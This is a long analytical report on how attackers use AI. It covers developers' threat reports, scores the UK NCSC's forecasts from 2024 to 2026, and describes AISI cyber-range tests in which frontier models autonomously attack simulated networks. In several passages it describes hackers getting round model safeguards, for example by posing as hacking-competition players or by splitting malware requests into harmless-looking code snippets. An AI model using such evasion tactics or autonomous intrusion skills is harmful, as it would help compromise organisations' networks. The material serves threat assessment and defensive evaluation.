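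| February 2024 | OpenAI | "limited, incremental capabilities" | Earlier expert tests of GPT-4 |
| January 2025 | Google | "not yet developing novel capabilities" | Gemini use by more than 40 groups |
| November 2025 | Google | "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations" | Five malicious programs |
| February 2026 | Google | No "breakthrough capabilities" yet | Gemini use that preceded phishing campaigns |
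| May 2026 | Google | "industrial-scale application of generative models" | An exploit, malware, accounts and investigated breaches |
| November 2026 | Google, quoted by Otto | "without a human in the loop for the first time" | Attack code and data on the attackers' server |

The most alarming judgments were mostly based on evidence from outside the attackers' AI accounts. Google relied on malware in November 2025 and on the attackers' own code and server a year later. Its wording therefore changed partly because it was looking in more places and partly because attackers were doing more.

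Google's view of productivity gains for attackers also changed. In January 2025 it presented them as a reason for calm. In November 2026 its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that the new attacks did not rely on "groundbreaking methods" but took advantage of unfixed flaws "with much greater speed and scale", as Mancini reported. Greater speed and scale are also productivity gains, but they had become large enough for Google to announce that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

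### What account records miss

The hackers behind exploit_agent used leading commercial models as well as locally hosted ones, which leave no record with the developer. PROMPTSTEAL sent its requests to a Qwen model through Hugging Face, so the model's developer would not have seen them in its own accounts.

Attackers can also hide behind other people's access. In May 2026 Google described Chinese-linked groups using software that pools accounts from several AI companies, which makes it harder to connect requests to one user. Criminals had also sold a chatbot called Xanthorox as an independent, self-hosted AI, but it ran on commercial models, including Gemini. Prices for stolen access to AI services more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. In one case an intruder set up AI services inside a victim's cloud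 account, where the use would appear to be the victim's.

No company can see everything its users do with rival models, so a developer's statement that it has "not yet observed" something may mean only that attackers were using another company's service. The operators in OpenAI's February 2025 report also appeared to have used, or tried to use, models from another American laboratory. Google did not believe that the criminals with the zero-day had used Gemini. Google said in February 2026 that it had seen no breakthrough, three months after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign, as MSSP Alert reported.

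Even complete conversations show what users asked for more clearly than what they achieved. In February 2026, Google reported that propagandists had used Gemini to help create articles, but it had not found the articles in circulation. The Chinese group UNC795 used Gemini several days a week, but the model refused to help it make forbidden tools. Investigators who count requests without checking the answers and what followed will overstate how much AI helped.

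Misuse can be hard to recognise when the requests look harmless. HONESTCUE, malware that Google found in September 2025, sent Gemini requests for short pieces of code that would not look malicious out of context. Google also caught a Chinese-linked group posing as a player in a hacking competition to get answers that Gemini had at first refused to give. The same question from a real competitor would have been innocent, so investigators often need to know who is asking before they can recognise misuse.

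The publisher also chooses which cases to describe. Microsoft picked those it thought would best help the industry track attackers' methods, and these may not be typical. Readers cannot infer a trend from a series of cases without knowing how many accounts investigators examined and how much misuse they missed. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse.

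Commercial interests could bias which cases the reports include, in either direction. Google is both an AI developer and a security company, and it promoted its AI Threat Defense product alongside the November 2026 findings. The reports' specific observations may be sound, but their broad conclusions deserve more caution.

### Why account records still matter

Account records are more direct evidence of whether attackers use AI, and for what, than phishing trials, tests of models or the traces of an intrusion. They can show what a known hacking group asked a model, when it asked, and the answer it got.

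The developers' records also cover work that leaves no trace on a victim's network, such as Forest Blizzard's radar research and Emerald Sleet's search for defence experts. In early 2024, when public concern was mostly about phishing, the records showed that attackers were widely using AI for coding. They can also show failures, such as refused requests, which an investigation of successful attacks would leave out.

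Hackers sometimes unintentionally reveal details of their operations to the companies whose models they use. The Iranian group Temp.Zagros, also known as MuddyWater, gave Gemini a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the server it used to control its malware. Google used the information to disrupt the group's campaign.

The evidence is stronger when companies connect accounts to attacks, as Google did with UNC6418. The group researched targets with Gemini and then tried to phish them, so it was probably not just curious or testing a new tool. To measure how much Gemini helped, investigators would also need to know how well the group found targets before it had Gemini and whether its phishing now succeeds more often.

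## The UK cyber agency's forecasts of 2024, 2025 and 2026, compared and scored

The NCSC has issued three assessments of how AI helps hackers, in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. All three express likelihood in the fixed terms of the probability yardstick. Most of the 2024 forecasts can now be scored because their target dates have passed, and the later assessments show how much the agency's judgments changed.

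### January 2024: more help with phishing than with exploits

In its first assessment the NCSC divided attackers into three classes and estimated how much AI would add to five of their activities over the next two years:

| Attackers | Reconnaissance | Social engineering, including phishing | Tools (malware, exploits) | Moving through the network | Taking data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Uplift |
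| Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised criminals | Moderate | Uplift | Minimal | Minimal | Uplift |
| Less skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant (from low base) | Moderate (from low base) | None | Uplift |

The scale rises from "minimal" to "moderate", then "uplift", then "significant uplift", so "uplift" on its own means more than "moderate". The agency expected AI to help the two more skilled classes of attacker as much with stealing data as with phishing, because a model can summarise stolen files quickly and pick out the valuable ones.

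The entry on tools for highly capable states gives a probability (40% to just under 50%), while the other entries give a size. The NCSC thought AI could generate malware that could evade security filters, but only if trained on good examples of exploits. It saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had collected enough malware to do this. Advanced attacks would also require training data, expertise and money, so the NCSC judged that sophisticated uses were "highly likely" to stay with groups that had all three, and that more advanced uses were "unlikely" before 2025.

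The agency's table and text are inconsistent about novices. In the text, the agency judged it "highly likely" that any limited uplift in malware, exploits, vulnerability research and movement through networks would go only to attackers who were already capable. But in the table, it rated the uplift in tools as moderate for novices and only minimal for organised criminals. Perhaps the agency meant that novices would gain only simple malware, but it did not explain the difference.

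The whole assessment assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI". The NCSC defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence, and warned that a breakthrough could greatly affect malware and zero-day exploits. It did not say how to recognise a breakthrough, so if attackers gained more than it expected, the agency could say either that the forecast was wrong or that the assumption no longer held.

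### May 2025: software flaws become the main concern

Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, the minister who launched the second assessment, said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment". Outsiders therefore cannot see all the evidence behind the change.

The NCSC now judged it highly likely that the most significant development would come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027, which would mean more attacks on systems that their owners had not updated. AI was also highly likely to improve the discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws (zero-days), but only for skilled groups that could adapt models or build their own.

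The agency also judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to be developed in the period to 2027, which means a chance of 25% to 35% on the yardstick. It said skilled people would "need to remain in the loop", though they would almost certainly experiment with automating parts of an attack, such as finding and exploiting flaws.

In this assessment, the NCSC saw training data as less of an obstacle than before. It still thought that only highly capable states could use AI to its full potential in advanced operations, but it was almost certain that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on those models and sell the results as a service.

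The agency assumed in 2024 that there would be no breakthrough, but in 2025 it wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which by its own yardstick means a probability above one half.

### November 2026: routine use by states and a warning about infrastructure

The NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, alongside its annual review on 3 November 2026. The agency judged it highly likely that Russia, China and other states would use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028, according to *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026). It thought attackers would mostly use AI to make familiar techniques faster and more widespread, not to run whole attacks autonomously.

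The annual review added a more specific forecast. The agency thought it "highly likely" that, by 2028, at least one ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, also reports that the agency called it "almost certain" that AI would act as a force multiplier. The agency named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure.

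In June, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had made a milder forecast that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The change from "likely" in June to "highly likely" in November does not by itself show a revision, because the two forecasts describe different events. Exploiting old technology at scale requires many attacks, whereas one attack would fulfil the November forecast.

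Horne made his most dramatic statement in a speech on 3 November, when he said there was "a real prospect" that cyber incidents would increase by an unprecedented amount within months. "Real prospect" is not a term on the yardstick, so the public cannot tell whether he meant a chance of 30% or 80%. He said the danger came from flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long and attackers could now find and exploit on a vast scale.

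As evidence of the change, Horne said software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Those fixes show that defenders were finding more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

News reports often changed the NCSC's probabilities. The headline of ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) stated the forecast as a certainty, and the article's first sentence called the attacks "likely", whereas the NCSC's term was "highly likely".

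### What changed between the assessments

| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect | Volume and impact of attacks almost certain to rise | Frequency and intensity of threats almost certain to rise | Speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors highly likely to rise |
| Main area of change | Social engineering | Vulnerability research and exploit development | Exploitation of long-tolerated flaws (Horne) |
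| New or old methods | Existing methods, improved | Existing methods, improved | Existing methods, faster and at larger scale |
| Known flaws | Attackers highly likely to find vulnerable devices faster | AI almost certain to make attackers better at exploiting them by 2027 | Attackers likely to exploit them at scale in old technology by 2028 (June) |
| Zero-days | Little change without a breakthrough | Skilled groups highly likely to improve | Less likely than the scaling of existing methods |
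| Automation | Advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | Attackers not expected to hand over whole attacks in most cases |
| Crime | AI likely to add to the ransomware threat | Skilled criminals highly likely to focus on selling AI tools as a service | AI-powered malware highly likely in a ransomware attack on infrastructure by 2028 |
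| Defence | AI will offset the threat, to an unknown extent | A divide between well-protected and vulnerable systems almost certain | Defenders keep a structural advantage if they act |

The NCSC's judgments about software flaws changed most between the first two assessments. In January 2024 the agency thought AI was "likely" to assist with exploits and vulnerability research, but expected any uplift to be limited. In May 2025 it was almost certain that AI would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws. In 2024 it listed reconnaissance, phishing and coding among attackers' existing uses of AI. In 2025 it was almost certain that they were also using AI for vulnerability research, exploit development and basic malware.

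The NCSC made exploits its main concern six months before Google announced malware that queried a language model in live operations, and a year before Google first identified a zero-day exploit developed with AI. This timing suggests that the NCSC was not simply reacting to the best-known cases. Evidence that AI could help with exploits had been public since April 2024, when GPT-4, working as an agent, exploited most of a small set of known flaws.

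The agency's 2026 position on zero-days is harder to interpret. ABC News reports that the agency said attackers were more likely to use AI to improve existing tactics than to find new vulnerabilities. The agency may have been referring to most attackers, which would be compatible with its 2025 forecast that skilled groups would get better at finding zero-days.

In all three assessments, the agency expected AI to improve existing attack methods more than create new ones. This sounded reassuring in 2024, when the main existing method discussed was phishing. By 2026 the existing methods included mass exploitation of unpatched software, and the agency accompanied the forecast with a warning about empty food shelves and power cuts.

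### How the 2024 forecasts turned out

The first assessment covered the two years to January 2026, though some of its forecasts ran only "to 2025". The scores below use public evidence.

| Forecast of January 2024 | Probability term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Untestable |
| The threat to 2025 will come from improved versions of existing methods | None | Right |
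| Social engineering will become more efficient | Almost certain | Right |
| Social engineering will become more effective | Almost certain | Right compared with templates, unproven compared with skilled writers |
| More advanced uses will not appear before 2025 | Implied by "unlikely" to appear | Right, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Sophisticated use will need expertise, resources and good training data | Highly likely | Right so far on expertise, wrong on training data |
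| Uplift in exploits and movement through networks will be limited, and only for capable groups | Highly likely | Probably wrong on "limited" |
| AI will contribute to the ransomware threat | Likely | Untestable |
| Capable criminal groups will sell AI tools | Almost certain | Right |
| AI in defence will offset the threat | None | Untestable |

The NCSC's most prominent forecast, about the volume and impact of attacks, is almost impossible to check. Attacks can increase for many reasons, and nobody knows how many there would have been without AI. The agency proposed its own test: increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would "indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI. By that test, a rise with any other cause would also count as a success for the forecast.

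The agency's later statements also leave it unclear whether the forecast came true. In the foreword to its annual review, the NCSC (2024) said criminals were using AI "to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks". A press release for Horne's first major speech used almost the same words and then referred to the January assessment, so the NCSC may have been repeating its forecast rather than reporting new evidence for it.

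The forecast that attackers would improve existing methods has better support. Microsoft found nothing particularly novel in hackers' accounts in February 2024, and Google reached a similar conclusion in January 2025. The NCSC's 2025 review again found attackers improving existing tactics rather than creating novel ones, according to the trade publication HSToday. A year later, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts, according to Constantin. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the four categories, the exploitation of public-facing applications, would include an attack through a zero-day that AI had discovered.

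The NCSC did not define "advanced uses", but gave advanced malware generation as an example. The state-linked groups that Microsoft and OpenAI described in 2024 mostly used their accounts for help with basic scripts and research. A state that had secretly trained its own model would not appear in those records.

The NCSC was wrong that attackers would need good training data for the most sophisticated uses of AI. Russia's APT28 used an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family in its PROMPTSTEAL malware in June 2025, and in November Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model for most of a spying campaign. Both groups relied on models that others had trained. The NCSC had partly foreseen this, since it saw a realistic possibility that such obstacles would matter less as better models spread. It was right that the most sophisticated users would be skilled groups.

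The Chinese campaign also means the forecast of "limited" uplift was probably wrong. A model that carried out most of an intrusion seems unlikely to have given a highly capable state only minimal help with moving through a network. This isn't certain, because nobody has measured how the same hackers would have done without Claude.

Overall, the NCSC forecast the direction of change more accurately than the reasons for it or its size. Some of its correct forecasts were also easy to make. It predicted in January 2024 that criminals would sell AI tools, but WormGPT had already been on sale the previous summer.

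### What would settle the automation forecast

None of the forecasts in the second assessment has clearly expired. "To 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, and the NCSC's press release of May 2025 used the phrase "the next two years", which would end in May 2027. Some already look right. Skilled attackers use AI to automate parts of their work, and criminals have sold Xanthorox, a chatbot that secretly ran on commercial models.

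The forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely is still open. Three developments come close to contradicting it:

- The Chinese campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 was advanced and had real victims, but people still made some of the decisions.
- exploit_agent, according to Google, found and exploited flaws with no human in the loop. But those flaws already had fixes, and many specialists would not call such an attack advanced.
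- Two AI models solved the hardest cyber range built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. This was a test on a simulated network, so it had no victims.

The forecast's score depends on the meaning of "development" as well as "fully" and "advanced". A laboratory test could prove the forecast wrong if the NCSC meant that nobody would build a system capable of such an attack, but only a real intrusion could do so if it meant that attackers would not carry one out. The assessment's next sentence, about skilled attackers remaining in the loop, suggests the second meaning.

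On that reading, one well-documented intrusion would be enough to settle the question if it met four conditions:

1. The attackers broke into a real organisation without its permission.
2. After they had chosen a target and started the system, no person made a technical decision or corrected the AI.
3. The AI completed every stage, from finding a way in to taking data or causing damage.
4. The attack would previously have required a skilled team, for example because the victim had fixed its known flaws and was watching for intruders.

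Traces on a victim's network would rarely show that the second condition was met. Investigators would need access to the attackers' server, as Google had with exploit_agent, or to the AI developer's records of the conversation.

A single such attack would count against the NCSC's forecast without showing that the estimate was unreasonable. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If "unlikely" means 30%, the agency would score 0.09 without such an attack and 0.49 with one, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who always said 50%. But events with a 30% probability should happen three times in ten, so it would take many forecasts to judge whether the agency's probabilities are accurate.

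The 2026 assessment is harder to refute on this point than the 2025 one, in which the agency forecast whether fully automated advanced attacks would exist at all. As O'Sullivan describes it, the agency's 2026 forecast was about what attackers would mainly do, and that could remain true even after dozens of fully automated attacks.

### Testing the forecasts for 2028

Much of the ransomware forecast depends on the meaning of "AI-powered malware". It could mean malware that consults a model while it runs, like the experimental PROMPTLOCK, or any malware that a criminal wrote with AI's help. The second kind may already be common, and investigators often could not identify it. Critical national infrastructure is also a broad category, which includes hospitals, electricity, water and finance, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*.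 Criminals have already used ransomware against its suppliers, including Synnovis, which works for the National Health Service. It is therefore uncertain whether AI will power the malware and whether anybody will be able to tell.

The forecast about routine use by China and Russia is less informative. Google had found more than 40 state-linked groups using Gemini by January 2025, and the NCSC's own review that year described Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers using language models. Unless the agency meant something stronger by "routinely", its forecast for 2028 may already have come true.

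### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

In 2024 the NCSC wrote that AI's effect on the threat "will be offset" by its use in defence, through better detection of attacks and more secure design. The forecast was optimistic but vague. The agency said more work was needed to understand how far AI would limit the threat, so it was not claiming that defenders would gain more than attackers.

In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected AI to help software developers and system owners, but saw only a remote chance that all of them would have access to AI for defence by 2027. It thought a "digital divide" would almost certainly open between systems that kept pace with the threat and a large proportion that did not. On this view, whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on the defender. A well-funded bank might become safer while a small council became easier to attack.

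In 2026 the agency's staff described AI's benefits to defenders as well as attackers. In June Paul Chichester, its director of operations, called frontier AI an opportunity. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*, reported that the UK government was using the models to find flaws that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find. The NCSC had also worked with AISI on a post about how AI could help defenders harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate their response. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* says that organisations could lay foundations now to "help retain a defender advantage".

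In September David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, set out why attackers could make freer use of AI. His post, the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, concerned agents that act on their own. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports his argument:

1. Attackers can easily tell whether they have succeeded. An exploit works or it doesn't, and automated systems do well with such clear signals.
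2. Defence often has no clear sign of success.
3. A failed attack may simply achieve nothing, whereas a failed defensive action can break the system it was supposed to protect. A bad firewall rule, for example, can stop part of a business from working.
4. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". He recommended that they start with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat intelligence, and judge further automation partly by how far its effects would reach and whether those effects could be reversed. He also said they should meanwhile keep improving security "the traditional way".

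His argument is strongest for responding to attacks and changing live systems. It applies less to finding flaws, because defenders can try an exploit on a copy of their own system and get the same clear signal as attackers. A clumsy attempt can also hurt the attacker by alerting the victim or revealing the attacker's methods.

Two months later the annual review concluded that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". According to Martin's account of the review, the NCSC reasoned that defenders own or operate the systems under attack, so they can monitor and change them and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The agency warned that this advantage was "not a given" and would require direction, investment and disciplined use of AI.

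Chismon's warning and the review are compatible. Defenders have better access to their own systems, but this helps them only if they act on what they find, which he thought was the hardest work to automate. The government's Project DROMOS used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks and found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities". Each still needed a fix that would not break anything else, and an attacker needs only one that remains unfixed.

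## How tests of AI models changed the verdict

Four weeks after its 2026 annual review, the NCSC announced "a major step change" in AI's offensive cyber capability. It cited a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which two OpenAI models took over the most sensitive part of a simulated company network without human help.

### How the tests work

Capture-the-flag tasks test a single break-in, and cyber ranges test a whole chain of steps. Testers also use exploit benchmarks, which mostly take real flaws that are already public and ask the model for a working attack. Epoch AI describes how several of the best-known tests are scored:

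| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | A vulnerable system, at one of four levels of difficulty | Retrieving the hidden string |
| CyberGym | Descriptions of 1,507 past flaws | Crashing the program, but not the repaired version of it |
| ExploitBench | Descriptions of 41 flaws in V8, a browser component that runs JavaScript | Up to 16 points per flaw for increasing degrees of control |
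| ExploitGym | Descriptions of 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs | Running the model's own code on the target |
| AISI's early cyber ranges | A position inside a simulated network and a goal | The number of steps completed |

Small differences in a benchmark's rules can change what its scores mean. ExploitGym switches off the standard protections that make flaws harder to exploit, while ExploitBench leaves them on. OpenAI runs another benchmark, CVE-Bench, without giving the model a description of the flaw or the program's source code, so the model must find the flaw as well as exploit it.

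The number of attempts matters too. AISI reports the average result of single attempts, but on OpenAI's internal ranges a model passes if any one of 16 attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 10% of the time would therefore pass OpenAI's test 81% of the time. The more generous measure is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the stricter one when a first failure would alert the victim.

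Testers also limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security testing company Irregular, found that recent models succeed more often with higher limits. A low score may therefore mean that the testers stopped the model too early.

None of these tests measures uplift, because none compares attackers with and without the model. An expert who could have broken into the network anyway might only save time by using a model that can do it alone. A novice might gain far more, but would still need to choose a target and get the model to carry out the attack.

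### From beginner puzzles to expert ones

AISI began testing models' cyber abilities in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and later to cyber ranges. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

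By then, the leading models scored about the same on the easier tasks. Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the tasks at AISI's "apprentice" level, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* notes that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and another OpenAI model had similar scores. Testers call a benchmark saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to show which is better.

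AISI also expresses progress as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. It measures length by how long a human expert would need. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

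It is hard to say by how much, because the models could complete even the longest tasks in the test. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit.

AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, so individual models' horizons could be quite inaccurate. The trend before Mythos Preview is more reliable, because the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. Results from the research group METR, which measures software engineering rather than hacking, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period.

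### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

A model can be good at separate tasks and still fail at an intrusion. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often write code or analyse a network well, but fail when they have to put such tasks in order or correct their own errors. AISI built its ranges to test for this weakness.

The first, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The second, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. Each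 tenfold increase in the computing budget brought a roughly similar gain in performance, and the researchers saw no plateau.

No publicly released model had finished either range before April 2026. The next results came quickly:

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never completed; 16 of 32 steps on average | Never completed |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Never completed |
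| GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Never completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten tries, the difference between three and six completions of "The Last Ones" could be chance. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

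The early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office computers of "Cooling Tower" and never reached the industrial equipment, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Anthropic called Mythos Preview a leap in cyber skills. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched it on many benchmarks and had not caused a catastrophe. In June 2026, Epoch AI tried to settle the argument by combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index and comparing each model's score with the trend since early 2025.

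Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain, but Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

Epoch found two reasons why earlier comparisons had missed this. One was that some testers had used an early version of Anthropic's model, not the much stronger one it gave to its partners in April. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" three times, as many as the early version but half as many as the stronger one.

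The other reason was saturation, which is easy to overlook when the highest achievable score is below 100%. In ExploitGym, models must use each flaw to run their own code, but the benchmark's makers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this. A score of 60% could therefore be close to the maximum. Epoch adjusted for this, and newer, harder benchmarks helped to separate the two models.

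On CyScenarioBench, which tests whole attacks, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5, completed 36.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored zero.

Anthropic's own tests gave similar results. Its earlier models could rarely write an exploit that let attackers run code of their choice on the target, but Mythos Preview often could, even with little information about the flaw. The company also tested models on 405 smart contracts (programs that handle money on a blockchain) that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited every flaw tested. However, these flaws were already known, and the model's training data may have included accounts of some of the thefts, so the result is weaker evidence that it could exploit undiscovered flaws.

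Most of the index's benchmarks test exploit development, and Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The seven-month lead is therefore evidence that AI had become better at turning known flaws into attacks, but not that it had improved as much at finding flaws.

### The missing defenders

Critics of AI cyber tests object that success against an undefended system doesn't show that a model could get past defenders, and the testers largely accept this. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, February 2025) describes an approach that already included adding defensive tools to AISI's ranges, because capture-the-flag tasks poorly represented defenders' monitoring. Yet when AISI reported on Mythos Preview in April 2026, it acknowledged that its ranges had neither active defenders nor defensive tools. Models were also not penalised for actions that would set off an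 alarm.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It was still unknown whether the model could attack well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also called for tests with active defenders, because undefended systems might soon be so easy to attack that they would not reveal differences in capability between models.

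Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that AI attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up, when an automated defender closed off connections and changed rules during the attack. The company sells defensive AI, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, results that vary this much are a reason to doubt that any single discount can convert a score on an undefended test network into a success rate against real companies.

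The objection is weaker for some targets than for others, because many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night and some have nobody watching at all. A test without defenders may be a fair guide to attacks on a small firm, though it is a poor guide to attacks on a large bank.

### "Zero Energy"

AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review its security design. The range represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The main change, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), was that AISI did not deliberately leave a way in.

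| Feature | "The Last Ones" | "Zero Energy" |
|---|---|---|
| Route for the attacker | Planted by AISI | None planted |
| Security | Weak | Many standard good practices, checked by experts |
| Automated defences | None | Protection software on the computers |
| People watching and responding | None | None |

The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, with no instructions on how to do it. They started with a connection to the network but no login details, and they had no internet access. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.

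GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 runs, and a technical fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, although AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Twelve successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, which is much firmer evidence of reliability than the three completions of "The Last Ones" in April.

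The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Many reports led with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that the time needed to build a test doesn't show how quickly human attackers would have passed it.

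AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses about the network, design experiments to check them, and build or repair their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. This matters because a model can find a planted route by recognising a familiar kind of weakness, whereas here the models had to work out an attack that the designers had not intended.

However, the designers had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. AISI wrote that the models effectively began as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about gaining access to it. The error made the test easier than AISI had planned, but not necessarily less realistic, since real companies make such errors too.

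Several other conditions helped the models. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates issued from September onwards. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies now use, so the models had fewer places to get lost but also fewer ways to break in.

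The automated protection on the computers only partly answers the objection about missing defenders, because no security team was there to notice the attack and no alarm could end it. AISI says the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network. The median run took 15 hours, which would give an alert team plenty of time to respond, though less if the attack started outside working hours.

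AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better supporting software or a skilled person guiding the model could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It plans to test the next version of the range from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which would measure the ability to break in separately from the ability to move around once inside.

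Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests and that AISI had expected the range to last much longer. AISI had set the range's difficulty with the earlier trend in mind, but the models still passed it on first use. AISI cannot put a number on how much harder "Zero Energy" is than "The Last Ones", so the exact size of the jump is unknown.

### How the NCSC read the result

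AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The tests came a week after the NCSC's annual review, so they were new evidence when the agency published its post on 1 December.

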